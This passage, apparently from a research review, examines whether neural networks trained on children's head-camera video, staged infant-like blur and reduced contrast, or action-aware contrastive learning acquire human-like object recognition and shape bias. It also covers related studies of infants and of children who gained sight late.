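In another test, Aubret and colleagues trained networks with SimCLR on MVImgNet, a collection of about 219,000 videos made by moving a camera around objects, then fitted a probe to classify images into ImageNet's thousand categories. The probe's accuracy was 40.3% when the network had trained on altered copies of single images, 42.4% when it had trained on pairs of frames from the same clip, and 44.3% when it had also learned about the action. Time and action therefore each added about two percentage points.

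Learning about actions also made recolouring less important, at least for the simulated toys. Without colour changes, accuracy dropped substantially for the network that only paired views over time, but much less for the one that also learned about actions. A network can match two views by colour, but colour doesn't reveal how far a toy has turned. A child's knowledge of movement could therefore partly replace the artificial recolouring used to train a network. However, the networks still received random crops and the exact rotation of every object, while a child has only a rough sense of how her hands have moved.

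### Children who cannot handle objects

If handling were necessary for learning to recognise objects, children who cannot hold or turn things should have lasting difficulty recognising them. Pereira and colleagues raise the possibility that disrupted movement also disrupts the views from which children learn. But all of their participants could handle the objects, so their study can't test this.

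*Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* provides indirect evidence from infants. It reports an experiment that familiarised infants with a single new object and then measured how they looked at others. The infants classified the objects by their shape skeletons, the lines that run through the middle of an object's parts like a stick figure. They had little experience with objects or words at that age, so comparing shapes probably doesn't require extensive handling. But they had been looking at things since birth, and the test doesn't show whether they could recognise an object from a side they had never seen.

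A child who can't turn a toy can still see its other sides when a parent turns it or carries her around the table. The networks trained on CO3D and MVImgNet got their views similarly, from a camera that moved around stationary objects. And the infants in Slone and colleagues' study saw outlines that were as varied when they weren't touching the objects as when they were. Handling objects is therefore a convenient way to get varied views, but not the only one. Experiments on animals more directly test the separate question of whether the learner has to cause the movement.

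### From one cup to cups in general

When a child turns a mug, she sees different views of it in quick succession. If she then puts it down and picks up a spoon, she sees the spoon next, and she may not see a plastic beaker until the following day. A learner that links views that occur close together in time will therefore link views of the mug to each other and sometimes to views of the spoon, but almost never to views of the beaker.

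Some of the missing connection can come from shape. A network that has learned how one mug looks from many sides may represent another mug similarly without seeing the two together, which would explain why videos of single objects helped networks recognise new members of a category. Actions can strengthen this effect because turning any teapot halfway round usually replaces the spout with the handle. Aubret and colleagues found that only their action-trained network represented two chairs seen from the same direction as more similar than one chair seen from two very different directions. But shape can't supply every category people use, since people sit on both beanbags and dining chairs, which look quite different.

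Words could connect objects that differ in shape. *The precision of 12-month-old infants’ link between language and categorization* describes an earlier experiment in which infants heard a different name for each object and, as a group, failed to form a category. They may have taken the different names as a sign that the objects were of different kinds. By about age two, children can often apply a name correctly to new objects after one experience with a named example, according to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*.

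Recognition of shape improves rapidly in the same period. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* reports a six-month study of children who could say an average of 52 nouns at 18 months and 213 at 23 months. Over those months, their score for recognising simplified models that kept only an object's basic shape rose from 53% to 83%. Their score for ordinary objects rose almost as much, from 60% to 87%, so part of the improvement may reflect knowing more names. Because vocabulary and recognition grew together, these averages can't show whether learning names taught the children to notice shape or noticing shape helped them learn names.

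## How far does a model get on a child's own video?

Training a network on a child's own video tests more directly than the experiments described so far whether human-like views are sufficient for human-like concepts, because the network learns from what a real child's camera recorded over months or years. But it can't separate the effects of gaze, handling and continuity, because they occur together in the recordings. Much of this work uses SAYCam, especially the recordings of Sam, which are the longest.

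### Guessing which episode a frame came from

In 2020, Orhan and colleagues introduced a training task called temporal classification. They cut one child's video into episodes of equal length and trained a network to identify which episode a single frame came from. Every frame in an episode has the same correct answer, so training encourages the network to respond to them similarly. This applies temporal slowness over a much longer span than training on pairs of neighbouring frames does.

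Episodes of 288 seconds worked best, which would divide Sam's 221 hours into about 2,760 episodes. In the example with the room, the object and the pose, a learner given episodes this long would mostly learn the room, since few objects stay in view for five minutes. But recognising Sam's kitchen only narrows a frame down to the episodes that took place there. To tell those episodes apart, the network has to use other things, such as the dishes on the table, and this may be how it came to represent objects.

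Orhan and colleagues compared temporal classification with two contrastive networks trained on the same video. One learned to match altered copies of the same frame, and the other also learned to match each frame with its immediate neighbours. In every test, linear probes did better with temporal classification than with either contrastive network, and sometimes they also did better than with a network trained on ImageNet.

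One test used labelled frames from Sam's video. A network trained on that video had already seen Sam's home, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean it could recognise chairs elsewhere. But networks trained on Alice's or Asa's video also did well on Sam's frames. In a harder test with Toybox, the researchers fitted the probe on 27 toys from each category and tested it on three others, and the networks still did reasonably well.

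The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture led the classifier to label it "cat". These parts usually included the cat but extended beyond it, so the network may have relied partly on the surroundings.

### How the child's video compares with photographs

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, measured how far such training falls short of training on photographs. They trained networks on each child's video separately and on all three together, and obtained their best results with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv3. Nine tests covered recognising objects and places and marking which pixels belong to an object. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of what the same design achieved after training on all of ImageNet, then averaged the nine percentages:

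| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips (Kinetics) | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Sam, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Alice, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| 200 hours of adults' first-person video (Ego4D) | 65.6% |
| Asa, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None | 18.6% |

These percentages slightly overstate the value of the child's video, because even an untrained network scores 18.6%. Measured from that baseline, training on Sam's video achieved about 63% of the improvement that training on ImageNet did. Training on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, worked as well as training on Sam's roughly 3.5 million frames, many of which are nearly identical.

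The table shows no evidence that a child's views are especially good for learning. Models trained on adults' first-person video did about as well, and those trained on YouTube clips, which are shorter and more varied, did slightly better. The averages have standard errors of 6 to 8 points across the nine tests, so the order of the video collections is uncertain.

However, DINO, like DINOv3, pairs altered crops of a single frame, so these networks never used the order of the frames. The comparison is informative about what the frames contain, but it provides little evidence about how much the continuity between them helps.

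The networks' representations were also less centred on objects. On CORe50's videos of objects, Orhan and Lake fitted a probe on six of the eleven settings and tested it on the other five, so a network that responded mainly to the background would score about 2%. The networks trained on children's video were worse at ignoring the background than the one trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet were also worse at this, which suggests that the cause is a lack of variety rather than the first-person viewpoint itself. This fits Aubret and colleagues' finding that changes of setting help, since Sam probably saw most cups in the same kitchen.

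Orhan and Lake also trained networks to generate pictures, then gave each one the top half of a picture to complete. The network trained on Sam's video could usually continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it did badly at details such as a dog's legs. The researchers scored the results with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. On photographs of single objects, the network trained on Sam's video scored 55.1 and the one trained on ImageNet scored 24.0. On frames from Sam's home, the network trained on Sam's video did better, scoring 45.9 against 62.8.

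Further training on about 2,000 object photographs lowered the first figure from 55.1 to 31.5. But a network trained only on those photographs reached 33.1, so two years of Sam's video added very little for this purpose.

### The value of seeing frames in order

*Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested what continuity adds by training two networks of the same design on Sam's 194 hours of video and letting only one of them use time. Both learned by masked prediction, which means filling in missing pixels. The video network received 16-frame clips, about 4.3 seconds long, with 90% of the content hidden in small blocks of space and time. The image network received single frames with 80% hidden.

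The researchers then trained both networks further on 2% of ImageNet's labelled photographs, about 25 per category. The video network scored 69% on new photographs, and the image network scored 57%. The video network also did better on altered photographs, by 12 points on those with a changed style, 9 points on sketches and 4 points on silhouettes. Texture is missing or misleading in these pictures, so the video network may have relied more on shape.

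This comparison is the clearest evidence from a child's recordings that continuity helps a learner recognise objects. However, the two networks had different shares of their input hidden, which Orhan and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the difference in results.

Video also lets a network learn about actions. On Something-Something, a set of clips of people performing 174 actions with varied objects, the image network did much worse than the video network. The gap was smaller on Kinetics, another set of labelled action clips, presumably because some actions, such as playing poker, can be recognised from a single frame. The network trained on Sam's video did about as well on both as one trained on 200 hours of Kinetics clips.

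But the network's representations of the clips showed little sign of the action categories until the researchers trained it on labelled examples. The categories began to appear after it had learned from ten labelled clips of each action.

The network was also worse at recognising actions that children learn to name early. Orhan and colleagues picked out ten simple actions whose verbs most children say by 30 months. After training on 50 labelled clips per action, the network's top five guesses included the right answer 56% of the time for these actions and 64% for the others. Its highest score was 97%, for turning the camera left while filming. The researchers suggest that the simple actions are harder because they are broader, since there are more ways to open something than to turn a camera left.

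### Would a whole childhood of video be enough?

To estimate the effect of the hours that Sam's camera missed, Orhan and colleagues trained video networks on 0.194, 1.94, 19.4 and 194 hours of his video. They then fitted a line of the form

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{hours}),$$

so that each tenfold increase in video adds the same number of points. Extended to a hundred times more video, roughly what a child has seen by the age of four or five, the line predicts a gain of more than 30 points on Something-Something and about 20 on Kinetics, with 50 labelled clips per action.

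These predictions make the strong assumption that the line will continue for two more factors of ten, although it is based on only four amounts of video, spanning three factors of ten. It can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Another strong assumption is that new hours of video will be as informative as the old ones. Most rooms of a house may appear in the first 20 hours, so going from 2,000 hours to 20,000 may mostly show the same rooms again, though a growing child also visits new places and does new things.

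The line doesn't predict one existing result. Adding Alice's and Asa's recordings to Sam's multiplies the hours by 2.4. If a hundredfold increase adds 30 points on Something-Something, this should add nearly six, but the network trained on all three children's video did no better than the one trained on Sam's alone. Orhan and colleagues suspect that the cause is dark, low-quality clips from the other two children. If so, the extrapolation applies only to more video as good as Sam's.

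However, the researchers kept the network size and image resolution fixed, and they cite a 2023 study by Orhan to support the idea that increasing these too could bring further improvement. The extrapolation makes it plausible that much of the gap is due to too little video, but only longer recordings could confirm this. The extrapolation also concerns accuracy after training on labelled clips, so it doesn't predict whether the network would ever group actions as a child does.

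### Predicting one moment from another

A different way to close the gap is to learn more from the same hours. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on BabyView's 868 hours. The training takes two frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart and divides each into 1,024 small patches. The network receives the whole of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, and learns to predict the rest of the second. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the frames, $m$ the revealed patches of the second and $\Psi$ the network, training minimises the average of

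$$\lVert f_2 - \Psi(f_1, m) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose a child slides a cup across a tray. The first frame shows what the cup looks like, and a patch or two of the second might show part of its rim further to the right. To predict the other patches well, the network has to shift the rest of the cup to the right too and leave the tray in place. It therefore learns to get motion from the few revealed patches and appearance from the first frame.

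The method has no positive pairs, so training doesn't push the network to represent different views identically. It also doesn't use the recolouring or mirroring that other methods rely on. It does crop at random, but it always takes the same crop from both frames.

### Reading out what the network has learned

Aw and colleagues slightly change the network's input and observe how its prediction changes, rather than fitting linear probes, which need labels.

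To find out where a point has moved, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. They run the network with and without the dot, and look for the place in the predicted second frame where the two outputs differ most. If $\tilde f_1$ is the frame with the dot at position $x$, the estimated movement is

$$\arg\max_u \bigl| \Psi(\tilde f_1, m)(u) - \Psi(f_1, m)(u) \bigr| - x.$$

The same procedure gives depth when the two frames come from two cameras side by side, like a pair of eyes, because near points shift more between the cameras than far ones.

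To find an object's outline, the researchers hide most of a second frame. They show only one patch of the object, copied to a new position, and the corners of the picture, left unchanged to indicate that the camera is still. If the patch comes from a cup's handle, a good network predicts that the whole cup has moved and the table has not. The researchers treat the parts that moved as the object, repeat this with the patch moved in eight directions, and combine the results.

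Aw and colleagues compared this network with DINOv3 and with V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts the representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels. They tested the usual versions of both models and versions trained on BabyView. Motion accuracy is the share of points that a model places within a set distance of the correct position, averaged over five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. Depth accuracy is the share of pairs of points in which the model picks the farther one, where guessing would give 50%. The outline score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

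| Model and training data | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model, BabyView | 65.0% | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| Zero-shot World Model, about 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0% | 96.1% | 0.61 |
| DINOv3, BabyView | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.48 |
| DINOv3, usual training | 37.5% | 63.1% | 0.48 |
| V-JEPA 2, BabyView | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| V-JEPA 2, usual training | 29.3% | 46.6% | 0.25 |
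| Best specialised system with the same input | 62.5% | 100% | 0.62 |

A network trained on children's video without labels did slightly better on motion than the best of the specialised systems, which learned their tasks from labels. That is impressive, but that specialised system had only two frames to work with, and a tracker that can follow points through the whole video scores 74.5%. The depth figures are also less exact than they look because they come from only 103 pictures, and a smaller version of the network scored 94.2%.

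Aw and colleagues conclude that their method bridges the gap between children's video and curated data. The table supports this only in part. Their network did clearly better on motion and outlines when it had about eight times as much video from more varied sources. DINOv3 did about as well on these tests after training on BabyView as after its usual training on a huge collection of photographs, and better on depth. At twice the resolution, a gap appeared for outlines, with 0.52 against 0.57. Part of the new method's success on children's video may therefore come from what the tests measure, since a network may not need to see many kinds of things to learn how surfaces move.

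### One child, in order

Aw and colleagues repeated the training with 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. This network did about as well on most tests as the one trained on video from all the children.

They then trained it in a single pass through this child's video, in order of the child's age. Networks that learn this way often lose what they learned earlier. The researchers shuffled ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. The day-long window roughly imitated how sleep might reorder memories. Performance remained similar on all tests.

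This removes one objection to such models, that children can't shuffle two years of experience and go through it repeatedly. But motion may be an especially easy case. Cups slide across trays much the same way whether a child is nine months old or two, so later video reinforces what the network learned from earlier video. Categories could be harder, because some things a baby sees every day, such as bottles and cots, become rare later.

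### Short physical events

The researchers also tested what the network predicts will happen when a hand moves something. They made 100 pairs of pictures, 20 for each of five kinds of event, such as a hand pushing one object into another, taking away an object's support, or moving an object while another stands apart. The network receives the first picture, the hand's position in the second, and a few patches of background. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first.

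By this measure, the network trained on BabyView was right 95% of the time when the researchers compared pixels and 99% when they used a measure of perceived similarity. V-JEPA 2 scored 96% with its usual training and 37% when trained on BabyView. Its scores come from comparing representations, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other network's.

The test is lenient, since a prediction can be blurred or misplaced and still be closer to the outcome than to the starting picture. On a finer scale, where 0 means no predicted change and 1 a perfect prediction, the network scored 0.84. It was good at moving an object as a whole, with an average error of 7 pixels, and worse at events involving support, where the error was 21 to 23 pixels. Because the network sees only two moments, the test can't show whether it predicts that a hidden toy still exists, which is one of the best-known questions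 about infants.

### Does the training or the readout do the work?

Aw and colleagues also trained networks with the hidden patches distributed equally between the two frames. One version hid 90% of each frame. Another hid 45% of each, which leaves about the same total number of patches visible as in the standard method. They read out each network in two ways, by making small changes to its input as described above and by simply matching the patches with the most similar representations. Each cell gives the score for matching, then for small changes:

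| Hidden in first and second frame | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% (standard) | 52.6% → 61.6% | 87.2% → 94.2% | 0.42 → 0.50 |
| 90% and 90% | 34.4% → 54.2% | 69.5% → 71.8% | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| 45% and 45% | 12.7% → 48.2% | 54.3% → 73.8% | 0.16 → 0.21 |

Both parts of the method help on every test, but to different degrees. For depth, the standard way of hiding patches matters most. For outlines, a network that had 90% of both frames hidden did almost as well as the standard one when the researchers used small changes to read out the outlines. When they used simple matching instead, even the standard network was worse at finding outlines than DINOv3 trained on the same video.

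Much of the success at finding objects therefore comes from the readout procedure, which the researchers wrote themselves. It contains no examples, but it assumes that an object is whatever moves together. Whether infants are born with a similar assumption is part of the dispute about what is innate.

### Objects without categories

A network that can find the outline of a cup and predict that pushing the handle moves the whole cup has learned something important about objects, but it may not treat the cup and a plastic beaker as the same kind of thing. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't address how named categories arise, and none of their behavioural tests requires such a category.

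V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView, one of the comparison networks, was the worst of all at following motion, at 21.5%. Yet a linear probe on the same network sorted pictures into ImageNet's thousand categories with 53% accuracy. How well a network follows motion is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about categories, and vice versa.

The best evidence that a network can form categories from one child's video without labels comes from Orhan and Lake. They trained a network on Sam's video, averaged its representations of each ImageNet category, and plotted the averages so that similar ones lay close together. Dogs tended to lie near other dogs, and birds, vehicles, food and clothing tended to group in the same way. An untrained network showed this pattern weakly or not at all. But the averages don't show how much the members of different categories overlap, and computing them required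 ImageNet's labels.

Orhan and Lake also looked up which photographs the network represented as most similar to a given one, which requires no averaging. These were often related in meaning, but the network also made errors. For one picture of an elephant, it returned dogs, monkeys and other mammals, and for a thatched roof it returned rolls of hay. A network that groups things by how they look would make both errors. Grouping by appearance often matches human concepts of animals, because animals of one kind tend to look alike, but it works less well for things that share a use.

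Infants seem to form some categories early. Orhan and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants aged three to four months saw pictures of one kind of animal, such as dogs, and then preferred to look at another kind, such as a bird. At that age, an infant has been awake for about as many hours as there are of video in BabyView's first release. But the infants may have learned the distinction from the pictures during the experiment, and nobody gave them labels like the ones researchers use to fit a probe to a network. For a fair comparison, researchers would show a network the same pictures and measure whether it responds to the bird as new.

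It is also hard to compare the model with children on motion and depth. Aw and colleagues measured how much training each ability needed to reach 80% of its eventual improvement. Depth took the equivalent of about 4 waking days, physical events 8, motion 17, and outlines at least 66. Infants take up to a few months to become sensitive to the depth cues that come from using both eyes. The researchers warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is, and that no matched tests for children and models exist yet. The network also began with sharp images, whereas a newborn's eyes and the visual parts of its brain are still developing.

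## Does it matter that infants begin with poor eyesight?

A full-term newborn can make out stripes only up to about one light-dark cycle per degree of visual angle, according to *Visual Maturation at Term Equivalent Age in Very Premature Infants*. An adult with normal vision can make out about 30. If a cup is close enough to span 15 degrees, the adult can make out about 450 cycles across it and the newborn about 15.

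*Visual Neuropsychology in Development* attributes the difference mainly to immature receptors at the centre of the retina and immature pathways from the eyes to the brain. Acuity, the ability to see fine detail, improves quickly in the first months and keeps improving until age three or four. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark, is also poor at birth. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combine decades of measurements of people from birth to age 25. They note that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. On their curves, sensitivity to colour starts near zero and also rises gradually.

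These limits could help an infant learn. Blur removes the glaze and the painted flowers from a cup but leaves the rounded body and the loop of the handle. A learner that sees only blurred cups therefore has to combine information from large parts of the image, and this habit could last after its eyesight improves. A learner that starts with sharp images could get by on small details and never develop the habit.

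### Children who gain sight late

Some children are born with cataracts, which cloud the lenses of their eyes. After surgeons remove the cataracts, many of these children have lasting trouble with configural face judgements, such as telling faces apart by the spacing of their features. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period, a limited time in early life when the brain must see faces in order to process them normally.

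Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that these children instead begin with eyesight that is too good. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) explains that the eyes keep maturing behind the cataracts, so a child's acuity after surgery is below normal for her age but better than a newborn's. She therefore skips much of the blurred phase. Vogelsang and colleagues supported their proposal with simulations in which neural networks learned to recognise faces from blurred images first and sharp ones later.

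Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, disputed the benefit of starting with blur and repeated the simulations with more controls. As one control, they trained a network on a mix of blurred and sharp faces throughout. If mixing works as well as starting with blur, the benefit comes from the blurred images themselves, not their order. But a newborn has no sharp images to mix in, so the best way to train a network may not be available to a child.

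The children's difficulties could also come from the months of vision they missed. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of early sensory experience, describes 14 premature infants whose eyes were covered for seven days during light treatment for jaundice. Afterwards, their preference for face-like patterns was weaker than it had been before and weaker than that of 15 untreated infants. The review also reports unusual face perception in people who had cataracts removed at two to six months of age. An infant treated at two months still has a long period of poor acuity ahead, so the two months she missed are a more convincing explanation than excessively sharp vision.

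A third possibility is that the children struggle with faces because they still see less sharply than other people. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* counts against this. It tested people who have seen only with their rods, the receptors for dim light, since birth. Their acuity was between a tenth and a sixteenth of normal, but they could read and recognise faces about as well as sighted people can in dim light, if the images were large enough. So poor acuity alone need not prevent these skills. But these people had continuous vision from birth, and their early vision was blurred, so their success fits both the critical-period explanation and Vogelsang's.

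The National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested that children might benefit if their acuity improved more gradually after cataract surgery. A trial could distinguish between the explanations, because it would change how sharply the children first saw without changing how long they had gone without sight.

### The dispute about colour

*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Marin Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about colour. Children who had gained sight late, through cataract surgery, were tested months or years afterwards and recognised far fewer objects in greyscale pictures than in colour ones. Sighted children of the same age did about equally well on both. Newborns see little colour, but children who gain sight late have normal colour sensitivity within days of surgery. The researchers suggest that seeing colour so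 well this early leads these children to rely on it too much, and their simulations with neural networks supported the idea.

Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the children's data and disagreed. Some of the sighted children named nearly every picture correctly without colour, so adding it could barely raise their scores. The original analysis treated a rise from 90% to 95% as equal to a rise from 50% to 55%, although the first halves the errors and the second removes only a tenth of them. Wallis and Martin instead modelled the odds of a correct answer, which accounts for this difference. Depending on their starting assumptions, the data were 3 to 33 times as likely if colour helped both groups equally as if it helped the late-sighted children more.

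Wallis and Martin acknowledge that the conclusion depends on the choice of statistical model. In an earlier version of the reanalysis, they also pointed out that every child saw the grey pictures first, so practice could explain some of the improvement with colour. Harder pictures, shown in random order, would avoid both problems. Until someone runs that test, the colour study is weak evidence that starting without colour matters.

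### Shape or texture

Researchers can control what a neural network sees far more easily than what a child sees. To find out whether a network relies on large-scale structure, they often use the cue-conflict test. It uses 1,200 pictures in which a program has given the shape of one thing the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of shape-based choices among all choices that match either the shape or the texture:

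$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Lu and colleagues give the average as about 96% for adults and 90% for four-year-olds, compared with 20% to 40% for most networks.

The shape bias measure leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a standard network chose the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. For the other 40%, it chose neither. A network could therefore have a high shape bias and still recognise few of the shapes.

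### Simulating 25 years of eyesight

Lu and colleagues trained networks on photographs they altered to match human eyesight at different ages, starting with a newborn's and improving as training went on. They blurred each picture to match acuity. In a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur had a standard deviation of 4 pixels for vision thirty times worse than normal and 0.13 pixels for normal vision. To match colour vision, they blended each picture with a grey copy and gradually reduced the share of grey.

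To simulate contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into its striped patterns and deleted those whose power was below a threshold. At an age of *t* months, the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{\beta\, P_{\max}\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ affects how quickly it falls. In one version, β was 0.0001, so at birth the program deleted patterns with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. On a cup, this would tend to remove the faint grain of the glaze and keep the boundary between a dark rim and a pale wall.

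The researchers trained three main versions on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million labelled photographs in 565 everyday categories. The simulated age advanced by one, two or four months with each pass through the photographs, so slower aging meant a longer simulated childhood. All tests used normal, sharp pictures. The three versions had shape biases of 90%, 83% and 70% respectively, compared with 34% for a network trained on unaltered photographs.

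The version with a shape bias of 70% also became slightly better at naming ordinary photographs, with 65.0% accuracy against 63.0%, but the version with a shape bias of 83% lost 4.3 points. Across the settings the researchers tried, versions with a stronger preference for shape were generally somewhat less accurate.

They then trained networks with only some of the simulated limits, using the two-month schedule:

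| Simulated limits | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The large effect of contrast is surprising because earlier simulations had concentrated on blur. The 41% and 73% figures each come from one training run, but the gap between them is too large to dismiss easily. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure and weak ones carry little except texture. A contrast threshold removes the weak coarse patterns, which blur leaves in place.

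The two alterations overlap, though. Fine patterns in natural images usually have low contrast, so a contrast threshold also removes much of the fine detail. The threshold also lasts longer in these simulations because contrast sensitivity matures later. The simulated contrast loss had more influence than the simulated blur, but the simulations don't compare the two at equal strength.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so the network might see newborn vision after adult vision. This network received the same range of alterations, but after the first 20 simulated months its shape bias stayed clearly below that of the network trained in the natural order. The difference held across three training runs, which is good evidence that the order adds to the effect of the alterations.

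The network trained in the natural order also first showed a strong preference for shape at the 20-month point. Lu and colleagues compare this with the shape bias that children show at around two years. But the evidence for the children's bias comes from studies of word learning, which test whether a child applies a new noun to other objects of the same shape. A child could recognise a knife by its outline without yet using shape to decide what else to call a knife.

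Most of these networks learned from labels on curated photographs, so the results concern image quality and the order in which it changes, not first-person video. The simulated newborn saw all 565 categories from the first pass, whereas a real newborn mostly sees a few faces and rooms. The researchers found a similar increase in shape bias in networks trained without labels, using SimCLR and a related method, but those networks also learned from photographs.

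### Shapes hidden in scenes

A high score on the cue-conflict test doesn't guarantee that a network can use shape elsewhere. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested networks on 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape, such as a forest whose trees form a cat. The network with the longest simulated childhood identified the shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary network. A network trained on pictures with swapped textures identified only 14.3%, although it had scored well for shape bias.

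The researchers also tested three large general-purpose models. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 21.2% of the shapes, GPT-4o 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do. The test may also have been unfair to the models it included, because the instruction printed in the paper's methods was to choose one of ImageNet's thousand labels, with no mention of a hidden shape. A model that recognized the cat but classified the picture as mainly a forest would be marked wrong.

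### Staged eyesight without labels

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues come closer to an infant's situation by combining gradually improving images with self-supervised learning from video. They trained networks to match neighbouring frames in CO3D's videos of objects. Over 30 passes through the videos, the images went from strongly blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour.

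On corrupted pictures, such as noisy or foggy ones, the networks trained with colour added gradually made 84.8% as many errors as AlexNet, an older network. The figure was 87.3% with the stages shuffled, 90.8% with full colour throughout, and 94.1% with the order reversed. With colour, blur and pairing over time together, it fell to 72.0%.

The researchers then trained networks on about 35,000 frames of Sam's head-camera video. The first 30% of training used the staged images, and the rest used ordinary augmentations. One comparison network saw the early stages in shuffled order, and another had standard training. Linear probes then classified frames from Sam's video into 26 categories:

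| Network | Accuracy: staged | Accuracy: shuffled | Accuracy: standard | Shape bias: staged | Shape bias: shuffled | Shape bias: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 54.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 29.1% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 63.0% | 56.3% | 54.9% | 45.1% | 34.2% | 41.1% |
| DINO, ViT | 55.1% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 59.9% | 43.5% | 52.6% | 24.0% | 21.7% | 19.3% |

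Staged training gave the best accuracy on Sam's frames with all four networks. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, it changed accuracy by only −1.9 to +1.0 points compared with standard training. Shape bias rose modestly, by 0.1 to 9.3 points. Cai and colleagues call these shape biases human-like, but their table includes no human scores. Their test covered only three kinds of object, and they divided each network's shape choices by the number of pictures that any of the three compared networks had classified by shape or texture. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those for people or for Lu's networks, and a score below 50% doesn't show that a network preferred texture.

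Eyesight alone can't explain the gains over standard training, because the standard networks never paired frames over time. With SimCLR, the researchers also lowered the temperature τ as the images became clearer, a change that has no counterpart in an infant's eyes.

The shuffled networks are a better control for order, but some of them seem to have trained badly. With 50 object categories from CO3D, one shuffled network reached only 16.8% accuracy, while standard training reached 80.4%. The natural order may therefore look beneficial partly because sudden changes in blur and colour disrupt training, especially with DINO.

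### The order of scenes

An infant's surroundings change along with her eyesight. In *Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues trained self-supervised networks on head-camera video from infants of different ages, starting with the youngest. They compared this order with reversed or disrupted ones, and tested the networks on recognising actions and objects. According to Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* page, the early recordings are slow and stable, often dominated by faces, ceilings and other large structures, and give networks a gentle start before faster scenes of crawling and handling objects.

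This experiment changes what is in the video rather than how sharp it is, so it can't support the hypothesis about eyesight. It fits temporal slowness, since stable features should be easier to find when little is changing. A real infant's vision is blurriest in the same months that her view changes most slowly, and either the blur or the slow change could help her learn.

### Shape bias without an infancy

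Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias without simulating development at all. They trained networks on ImageNet's labelled photographs and added ordinary augmentations one after another, applying them at random throughout training:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
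| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops limited to at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Augmentations applied to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Avoiding small crops made the largest single difference. A small crop of an elephant may cut off its outline but will usually still show its skin, so texture becomes the more reliable clue. SimCLR and DINO depend on crops that have this disadvantage. Networks can therefore be biased towards texture because of how researchers prepare the pictures, even if the pictures contain plenty of information about shape.

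When Hermann and colleagues added each alteration separately to standard crops, noise raised shape bias to 30.7%, more than blur (25.2%) or colour distortion (25.8%). This fits Lu's finding that contrast matters more than blur, because noise hides faint patterns much as poor contrast sensitivity does.

A network can therefore come to prefer shape, as people do, without anything like infancy, so a human-like shape bias is poor evidence of a human-like cause. But simulated development probably adds something to ordinary augmentation. Lu and colleagues trained all their networks with random blur, greyscale and brightness changes, and avoided very small crops, yet the network without simulated development had a shape bias of only 34%. Training a network on the same photographs with Hermann's strongest augmentation settings would give a fairer estimate of how much simulated development adds.

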